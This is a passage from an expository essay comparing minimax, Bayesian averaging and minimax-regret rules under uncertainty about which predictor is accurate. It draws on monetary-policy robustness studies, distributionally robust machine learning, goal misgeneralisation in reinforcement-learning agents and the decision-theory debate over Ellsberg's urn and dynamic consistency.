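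How large a policy's shortfall looks depends partly on the units. A loss can rise by a large percentage because it was small to begin with. Kuester and Wieland therefore convert each shortfall into the rise in the standard deviation of inflation that would increase the loss by the same amount. One of their policies raises the loss in one model by 53 per cent, which is equivalent to a rise of only 0.16 percentage points in that standard deviation. In the same units, with λ = 1, the largest shortfall across the four models is 0.32 points for the Bayesian policy and 0.77 for the minimax policy.

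Kuester and Wieland judge the performance lost by insuring against the worst case to be moderate. In a revised version of their paper (2008), they extend this judgement to a central bank that cares only about inflation and steady interest rates, and contrast it with Levin and Williams's finding that no simple policy was robust in that case. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they use different economies and different units. In both, the minimax policy did much worse than the Bayesian one in a largely backward-looking model.

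Although the minimax rule protects against choosing the wrong model, its policy was also more sensitive than the Bayesian policy to small mistakes in carrying it out. If the bank gave slightly too much weight to last quarter's interest rate, the loss in the most backward-looking European model rose sharply, because the minimax policy was already close to the point where the economy in that model becomes unstable. The Bayesian policy was farther from that point.

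Which model was worst depended on how heavily the bank penalized large swings. The standard loss squares each deviation from the bank's targets. When Kuester and Wieland raised deviations to the tenth power instead, the weight needed on the leading model fell from 96 to 78 per cent, and the most backward-looking model received the other 22 per cent. Output varied a great deal in that model, and the new loss penalized that variation more heavily.

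They also tested the compromise between average loss and worst loss. In their example, the bank puts almost all its trust in one model but gives the worst case half the weight in its objective. With λ = 1, the shortfall in the trusted model fell from 0.13 points under pure minimax to 0.09. The shortfall in the most backward-looking model stayed almost the same, at 0.78 points. That model was neither the trusted one nor usually the worst one, so it had very little weight in the compromise.

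The 2008 revision adds that the minimax rule cannot use new evidence about which model is right. It recommends that the bank calculate model probabilities from data collected after the currency union began in 1999, and use those probabilities in the averaging part of the compromise.

Whether a minimax policy is cautious or aggressive can also depend on which errors researchers allow for when they construct the set of possible economies. Onatski and Williams started from one small model of the American economy and estimated how wrong it might be, including in its parameters and the behaviour of economic shocks. They then computed Bayesian and minimax policies from these estimates. They concluded that earlier work on robust policy, which had recommended aggressive changes in interest rates, had probably overstated the uncertainty about slow movements in the economy.

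### Noise and rare shifts

In machine learning, some groups of cases are noisier than others, much as some economies are harder to stabilise. Group DRO applies the minimax rule to such groups. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, argues that it can protect the noisiest group instead of the one whose conditions have shifted most.

His alternative splits the expected squared error in each environment e into two parts:

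loss in e = (mean error in e)² + (variance of the errors in e).

The first part, the squared mean error, measures how far off the predictions are on average, and shifts usually appear there. The second part measures the scatter around that average. The existing method anchor regression minimises the average scatter plus γ times the average squared mean error. Londschien instead averages the squared mean error over only the worst fraction α of environments, which gives large shifts more weight without giving extra weight to noise.

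In his first example, 90 per cent of the data come from common environments that shift one input by 1 unit. The other 10 per cent come from rare environments that shift a second input by 3 units. The noise in the quantity to predict has a variance of 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones. The example's equations imply these losses.

| Method | Loss in common environments | Loss in rare environments |
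|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| Londschien's method, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

Under ordinary averaging, noise makes the loss slightly higher in the common environments than under the rare shift. Group DRO therefore focuses on reducing the loss in the common environments, and the loss under the rare shift rises. Anchor regression needs a γ of at least 10 to cover the rare shift, which makes it conservative about both inputs. Londschien's method covers the same shift with γ = 1 and does better than anchor regression in both kinds of environment.

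Group DRO is still the best of the four by the minimax rule's standard, though, since its largest loss is 3.21, compared with 3.45 for Londschien's method. A planner must decide whether to limit the total loss or only the part that the shift adds. Minimax regret would remove some of the noise from the comparison, but Londschien points out that it cannot remove noise in the inputs, because the harm from that noise depends on how heavily the prediction relies on those inputs.

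Concentrating on the worst environments also means estimating from fewer environments. In simulations of three examples, a smaller α gave better results when the training set had at least 1,000 cases, but it could give worse results in one of the examples when the training set was smaller.

### Conditions that nobody had listed

None of these calculations shows what happens when no model on the list is accurate. Levin and Williams tried their Bayesian policies in five other models of the economy. The policies with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 had worked well in the original models and worked tolerably in the new ones, with losses 5 to 52 per cent above the best possible. Those with λ = 0 had worked badly in the original models and did worse in the new ones, with losses 56 to 190 per cent above the best possible. Levin and Williams did not test the minimax policies this way, so their results don't show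 which rule is safer when the true model is missing.

Freni and colleagues compared the two rules on unlisted conditions, using data on Californian house prices from the 1990 census. They treated the 25 largest counties as environments and divided them into five groups of neighbouring counties. For each group, they trained on the other 20 counties and recorded the largest error among the five left-out counties. Their theory guarantees the minimax forest's worst-case error for a test county only if that county's data follow the distribution of one training county or a mixture of several, which may not be true of a new county.

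| Counties left out | Ordinary forest | Minimax forest | Group DRO with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.351 |
| Group II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.919 |
| Group III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.005 |
| Group IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.366 |
| Group V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.768 |

The minimax forest's worst error was about 3 to 23 per cent smaller than the ordinary forest's for four of the five groups, and the improvement was statistically significant for three. For Group II, its worst error was 24 per cent higher. House prices in those counties were relatively easy to predict, and the researchers suggest there was little to gain from a method that concentrates on difficult counties. When they instead drew 200 random sets of five test counties, the minimax forest had the smaller worst error in 126.

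So the minimax rule helped more often than not, even without the guarantee. This may be because a new county with unusual prices resembles the difficult training counties more than the average one, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Group DRO did worse than the ordinary forest for every group and had the largest worst-case errors in the researchers' simulations with two to eight environments. Group DRO used a neural network and the other methods used forests, so these results don't show that the minimax objective failed. The housing comparison did not include a neural network trained on the average error, which would have separated the effect of the objective from that of the model. The two forests share a design, so the difference between them is better evidence about the rules.

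Londschien tested a more dramatic change using New York taxi fares. He trained models to predict fares from about 6 million trips in July 2019, treating each of 261 pickup zones as an environment, then tested them on about 203,000 trips from April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Among models with about the same average loss, those that concentrated the penalty on the worst zones had a lower average loss over the worst tenth of the test data. This held for linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks. The study compared two ways of penalising shifts, not minimax with plain averaging, but it suggests that focusing on rare shifts can also help in conditions that were absent from every training zone.

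### An agent that learns the wrong goal

In the studies so far, doing better under one predictor meant doing worse under another. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a case without this conflict, where averaging failed because training was imperfect.

The researchers trained agents to play simple grid games. In one, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training mazes, so a mouse that always runs to that corner does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. If the agent learns to run to the corner and later meets mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it will still navigate skilfully, but to the corner instead of the cheese. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

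Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, and the return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less) lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then gets an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse may miss nearly every reward.

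Minimax regret training does not allow this. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, so a failure counts in full even if it is rare in ordinary training. The researchers prove that an agent within 0.01 of the smallest achievable worst-case regret falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible return under any mix of the available mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, so it can act differently in each one and the best policy has no regret in any of them.

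For the same reason, exact averaging would also succeed, as long as every maze had some weight. But averaging fails in this setting because a learner that stops early can ignore mazes with small weights.

The ordinary minimax rule, which doesn't use regret, would not be a safe substitute. If some mazes are unsolvable, every policy's worst return is zero, so the rule ranks a mouse that looks for cheese the same as one that runs to the corner. The paper proves that the rule can fail when the best achievable return is low in some mazes.

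The experiments used three games. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so a mouse can do well by collecting every key it sees. This wastes time in levels with many keys and few chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They tested each agent only on levels where the behaviour differs.

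Agents trained on the average needed a share of about 10 per cent in the first and third games and about 1 per cent in the second. With smaller shares, they learned the wrong goal. In the first game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent, and some at much lower shares. The best method succeeded in every game at every nonzero share the researchers tried.

That method had two advantages that a developer may lack. Its adversary could edit old levels to make similar ones, and it had access to the best possible return in each level, which the researchers computed with an algorithm written for each game. Without such an algorithm, an adversary has to estimate that return, for instance from the agent's highest return so far in that level.

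In the game with keys and chests, this estimate made the editing method do worse than ordinary averaging. An untrained agent rarely gets a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the highest return so far was far below the best possible return. The agent's regret therefore seemed small, and the adversary passed over the levels it should have chosen. The errors had less effect on a simpler adversary that could only replay levels, because it lacked the flexibility that had helped the editing method when the regret estimates were accurate.

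The adversary also needs some access to the conditions the agent will face. If no training level separates the two goals, replaying old levels can't reveal the difference. In one variation, none of the original training levels separated the goals, but edits could turn an ordinary level into one that did, and the editing method succeeded. The accuracy guarantee matters here because the adversary can prepare the agent only for levels it can reach. The researchers also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, though a designer who never thought of moving the cheese may not have specified it correctly there.

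### When each rule did better, and what else could explain it

The minimax rule did best when a different policy could improve the outcome in the worst environment, as in the forest simulation. It did badly when the worst case was mostly unavoidable, because of noise or an economy that no policy could steady. Averaging did best when the predictors allowed a compromise and each had enough weight to influence the result. Minimax regret combined some advantages of both, but only when the best achievable result in each case was known or easy to estimate.

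Some of these differences may come from tuning. In the taxi study, Londschien matched the methods by their average loss on the April 2020 test data. A developer in July 2019 would have had to choose γ and α without those data, and might have chosen worse values. The central-bank studies avoid this problem by calculating each policy directly from the models. They can do this only because they treat the models' parameters as known.

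Errors that all the predictors share are harder to detect. Earlier research on American monetary policy had found that formulas that adjust last quarter's interest rate, instead of setting a new one from scratch, worked well across several models. The economist Thomas Sargent suspected that the models were too similar. All of them assumed that people look ahead, and when other economists tried such formulas in the backward-looking model, the economy usually became unstable. Levin and Williams included that model for this reason, but all three of their models still assume that the central bank can measure the output gap without error. If that assumption is wrong, neither averaging the three models' results nor using the worst of them will correct the error.

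The choice of test can also favour one rule. The central-bank studies compared average losses using the same equal weights that had produced the Bayesian policy, so no other policy of the same form could have had a lower average. In the housing study, the score was the largest error in any test county, the kind of error the minimax forest tries to reduce. A mortgage lender working across all 25 counties might care more about the average error and could reasonably prefer the ordinary forest.

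## Is it rational to prepare for the worst predictor?

Experiments can measure how much a person loses by following the minimax rule, but they can't settle whether a rational person may follow it. Many decision theorists think not, because of a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage set out axioms, or conditions, on a person's preferences among options whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. He proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she gave every state a probability and maximised the average value of the results. The state of the world includes which predictor is accurate, so she also acts as if she gave each predictor a weight and used the same weights in every decision.

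A minimax policy is also Bayesian for some weights, but those weights depend on the losses, so they change from one decision to the next. This violates the sure-thing principle, the axiom that if two options have the same result whenever some event occurs, that shared result should not affect the choice between them.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn is the standard test of this principle. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The last column below shows the worst case over all possible proportions.

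| Bet | Payoff on black | On red | On yellow | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person may prefer black to red, and also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the reverse. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets pay 10 on yellow instead of nothing. The minimax rule leads to the same choices. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), who survey the many experiments on such urns, describe the pattern as a violation of key rationality axioms. Defenders of these choices reply that the axioms are too strict.

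### A taste for hedging

The economists' version of the minimax rule comes from the 1989 paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. In it, Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the independence axiom and add another axiom. Independence plays much the same role as the sure-thing principle when options can be mixed. A half-and-half mixture of two bets pays, in each state, the average of what the two bets pay. Independence requires that if you prefer bet f to bet g, you also prefer a mixture of f with any third bet h to the same mixture of g with h.

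Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h pays the same amount in every state, a condition they call certainty-independence. Mixing in a constant payment cannot offset a bad result in one state with a good result in another, but mixing in a bet whose payoff varies can. For example, a bet on red and a bet on yellow each guarantee nothing, while an even mixture of the two pays 5 on either colour and is worth 3.33 whatever the proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume uncertainty aversion, the axiom that a mixture of two equally good bets is never worse than either one. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* (2012), Dean and Ortoleva interpret Schmeidler's version of this axiom as a preference for hedging.

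It takes only a few steps to get from hedging to the worst case. Measure payoffs in units of utility, and let V(f) be the constant payment that the person finds exactly as good as f. By certainty-independence, adding an amount to every payoff of f adds the same amount to V(f), and doubling every payoff doubles V(f). Now take any two bets and subtract from each its own value, so that both are worth zero. By uncertainty aversion, their even mixture is worth at least zero, and so is their sum, which is twice the mixture. Adding the two values back gives

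V(f + g) ≥ V(f) + V(g).

A function with these properties is always the lowest of some family of weighted averages of the payoffs. The weights in each average cannot be negative, because raising a payoff never makes a bet worse, and they add up to 1, because a constant payment is worth itself. Each average is therefore an expected value under some probability distribution, and

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[f]

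for some set C of distributions.

The theorem does not require C to be the whole list of predictors. With two predictors, someone who takes C to be all blends with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on the first also satisfies the axioms, and she is far less pessimistic than someone who follows the minimax rule. The argument for using the whole list has to rest on the accuracy guarantee, which gives no grounds for any narrower range.

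### A bet that free information spoils

The most serious problem for the minimax rule arises when the agent receives new information. Suppose X records a fair coin toss as 1 or 0, and Y is a second number that nobody can see. Predictor A gives probability 1 to Y = 1, and predictor B gives probability 1 to Y = 0. A bet pays 3 points if X is 1 and loses 2 points if X is 0. Its expected value is 0.5 points under both predictors, so a minimax agent accepts it.

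Before the agent answers, someone offers to tell it for free whether X and Y are equal. If they are equal, X must be 1 according to A and 0 according to B. If they differ, X must be 0 according to A and 1 according to B. Both predictors gave each message a probability of one half, so neither message is evidence for A or B.

| Message | Value of the bet if A is accurate | Value of the bet if B is accurate |
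|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X and Y are equal | 3 | −2 |
| X and Y differ | −2 | 3 |

An agent that updates each predictor and then reapplies the minimax rule will refuse the bet whichever message it gets. If it foresees this, it will give up as much as 0.5 points to avoid hearing the message. If it doesn't, it may give up 0.1 points for the right to decide afterwards, planning to accept, and then refuse, for a net loss of 0.1 points in every state.

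A Bayesian who puts weight w on A accepts after "equal" if w is above 0.4 and after "differ" if w is below 0.6, and the message never makes her worse off. At w = 0.7 she accepts only after "equal", and her average gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Between 0.4 and 0.6 she accepts either way, so the message makes no difference.

Statisticians call this spreading of the possible probabilities "dilation". Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example in which an outcome is 1 with probability 2/3 and its relation to a signal is unknown. Before seeing the signal, a minimax forecaster plans to predict 1, which would be wrong a third of the time. After seeing any signal, she considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible, so she predicts by tossing a coin and is wrong half the time.

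In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) base their case against such preferences on results like these. They think a statistician who would rather not look at the available data should be embarrassed. They find avoiding data especially odd here, because a lack of reliable information is a common reason for pessimism.

### Deciding before the message arrives

The agent can avoid the loss by deciding in advance to accept the bet whatever it hears. That policy is worth 0.5 under both predictors, and no other policy guarantees more. If the agent accepts with probability a after "equal" and b after "differ", the policy's average value across A and B is (a + b)/4, which is at most 0.5.

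In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply in the same journal issue, Siniscalchi argues that "information aversion" is therefore the wrong name. Someone who can commit never loses by receiving information, because she can commit to ignoring it. The agent pays to avoid having to choose with its later preferences.

One of his examples uses an urn with the same proportions as Ellsberg's to separate the two effects. Without information, a person chooses between a bet on "black or yellow", which guarantees 3.33, and a bet on red, which guarantees nothing. If she first learns whether the ball is yellow, she can plan to bet on "black or yellow" when it is and on red when it isn't, which guarantees 6.67. But she can't commit to this plan. Once she hears that the ball is not yellow, the worst-case probability is 1/3 for black and zero for red, so she bets on black, and her guarantee is 3.33, the same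 as without the information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes, since he can't reason the craving away. But they regard a set of probabilities as a tool for thinking, which a person can replace if it works badly for her. Siniscalchi answers that she could discard the model if she disliked the choices it implied. If she keeps it after reflection, he argues, those choices simply reflect her preferences, and he sees no objective way to call some urges legitimate and others not.

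Keeping to a plan has a drawback too, because it can make a person's choice depend on money she has already spent. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, a person facing Ellsberg's urn can first pay 3 to raise her payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. She then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, she bets on black or red. Her best plan is to pay and bet on red, which guarantees an expected 3.67 after the cost. If the price were above 3.33, her best plan would be to keep her money and bet on black. So if she keeps to her plans, she bets on red after paying and on black after not paying, although in both cases she knows the same thing about the ball and can win the same prize.

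Economics teachers tell students to ignore money already spent. Siniscalchi points out that the price matters only because it determines which plan is best. The bet on red made sense because, together with the payoff on yellow, it hedged against the unknown proportions. But he shares some of the critics' discomfort, because a prize the person can no longer win now affects how she treats the remaining uncertainty.

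These examples illustrate a general result, which Siniscalchi describes as well known. We can have any two of the following, but not all three: full freedom in our attitude to unknown probabilities, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that we remain willing to carry out. Under Savage's axioms, we have the last two but not the first.

### Who moves first?

Grünwald and Halpern treat the conflict as a confusion between two games against a bookmaker who picks the accurate predictor. In one game, the bookmaker picks before the message arrives, and the agent does best to follow the policy it fixed in advance. In the other, he picks afterwards, and the agent is right to refuse the bet. Each game has a consistent solution, and the agent's choices conflict only if it plans for one game and then plays the other.

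The accuracy guarantee describes the first game, because the same predictor is accurate whatever the message is. For the coin, the least favourable weights on A run from 0.4 to 0.6, and a Bayesian with any of these weights accepts the bet after either message. An agent that adopts such weights before the message and updates them by Bayes' rule will therefore carry out the minimax plan without having to commit to it in advance. A different bet may require different weights, however.

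A plan made in advance can still use the message. Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door, which hides a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Nobody knows how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats, so after he opens one, the chance that the car is behind the contestant's own door could be anything from zero to one half. Suppose there is a tiny fee for switching. The policy that is minimax in advance is always to switch, which wins the car two times in three. A contestant who recalculates after the door opens will switch, and win, only about half the time, whatever the host's habits are.

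### Adding predictors until the conflict disappears

Another remedy is to use only sets of distributions for which the conflict cannot arise. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proposed a condition called rectangularity. A set is rectangular if it includes every distribution formed by combining any predictor's probabilities for the messages with any predictor's probabilities for what follows each message, possibly a different predictor for each one. Grünwald and Halpern prove that for these sets, whatever the losses, updating each distribution and then applying the minimax rule gives a policy that was also minimax in advance.

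For the coin, we would have to add two predictors. One follows A after "equal" and B after "differ", so it gives X = 1 with certainty, and the other gives X = 0 with certainty. The worst value of the bet is then −2 from the start. The agent refuses the bet both before and after the message, so it is consistent, but only because it no longer uses the one claim both original predictors agreed on, that the coin is fair.

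*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) recommends adding experts to a group until their opinions form the smallest rectangular set containing the original opinions. This suits someone who thinks that different predictors may be right after different messages. But the guarantee that one of the original predictors is accurate rules out the added experts' views, unless they happen to match the accurate predictor's.

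The set also has to match the information the agent will receive. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the distributions for Ellsberg's urn are rectangular for someone who will learn whether the ball is black, but not for someone who will learn whether it is yellow. They object that a theory of rational choice should apply to whatever information a person has. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find a comparable condition for smooth ambiguity aversion, a softer rule, so it avoids these conflicts in fewer situations than one might expect.

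An agent can also accept the result and avoid the message. In the coin example, this secures the full 0.5 if the agent loses nothing by avoiding the message. But an agent that often meets such messages will keep giving up value to avoid them unless it can fix its policy in advance.

### Does the guarantee support equal weights?

Even if Savage's axioms are right, they don't determine which weights the hospital should use. A manager can satisfy them by putting 99 per cent on forecast A or by putting 1 per cent on it. Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), who criticise the rival theories, credit the pioneers of those theories with exposing this gap.

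The traditional way to fill the gap is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any. It has some appeal here because swapping the names of the hospital's two forecasts wouldn't change the accuracy guarantee, and equal weights are the only weights the swap wouldn't change. But this argument assumes that the hospital must have a single set of weights, and the minimax rule is also unaffected by the swap.

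Equal weights also depend on how the forecasts are divided up, as the duplicated forecast showed. Near-copies are harder to deal with than duplicates. Suppose A's team splits over a detail, and instead of forecasting that 5 per cent of patients will be unfamiliar, one half forecasts 4 per cent and the other 6.

| Weights on 4%, 6% and 45% | Expected share of unfamiliar patients | Classifier | Checks | Nurses |
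|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 18.3% | 3.67 | 4.67 | 5.5 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 25% | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Equal weights on the three forecasts break the tie firmly in favour of the classifier, although nobody has learned anything about the patients. If the two halves had given identical forecasts, the hospital could have counted them as one. But near-copies are different distributions, so somebody has to decide how similar two forecasts must be to share a weight. In the second row the halves share one weight, but the guarantee gives no reason to prefer that row to the first. If the halves had reached their similar figures independently, their agreement might even justify extra weight.

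The minimax policy is still to use the nurses, with a loss of 5.5 points. The minimax regret lottery barely changes, using the classifier for 43 per cent of patients instead of 42. Rules that depend only on extremes are vulnerable to wild forecasts, but near-copies hardly affect them.

The hospital would be justified in weighting the forecasts equally if it knew that the accurate one had been chosen by something like a fair draw, but it is guaranteed only that one of them is accurate.

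### Where the two sides part

Siniscalchi does not dispute the critics' main calculations, and he agrees that an agent should never end up with a result that is worse in every state. Both sides also use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains its consequences to her without giving her new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect a person to change her preferences once she sees that she would pay to avoid free information. Siniscalchi assumes that she has already had the chance to do so, and he regards the demand for consistency over time as the critics' taste in models.

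They also disagree about why people choose as they do with Ellsberg's urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often knows more or can alter the odds. Caution is sensible there but a mistake with an urn that nobody can tamper with. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that most subjects, across several countries and age groups, make this mistake, and he points to experiments that tried to rule it out. He doubts that abstract argument can settle the matter and would rather study how people behave when information arrives over time.

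Most of this dispute has no practical effect for a hospital that sets one policy and keeps it, because no new information arrives to upset the plan. Its choice depends on whether anyone has trustworthy weights for the forecasts. The dispute matters more when decisions arrive separately. Suppose one bet pays 3 points if forecast A is accurate and loses 2 if forecast B is, and another bet does the reverse. A minimax agent that considers each bet alone refuses both, although together they guarantee a gain of 1 point. A Bayesian accepts at least one of them, whatever her weights. The minimax agent can secure the point only if it knows that both bets are coming and treats them as one decision.
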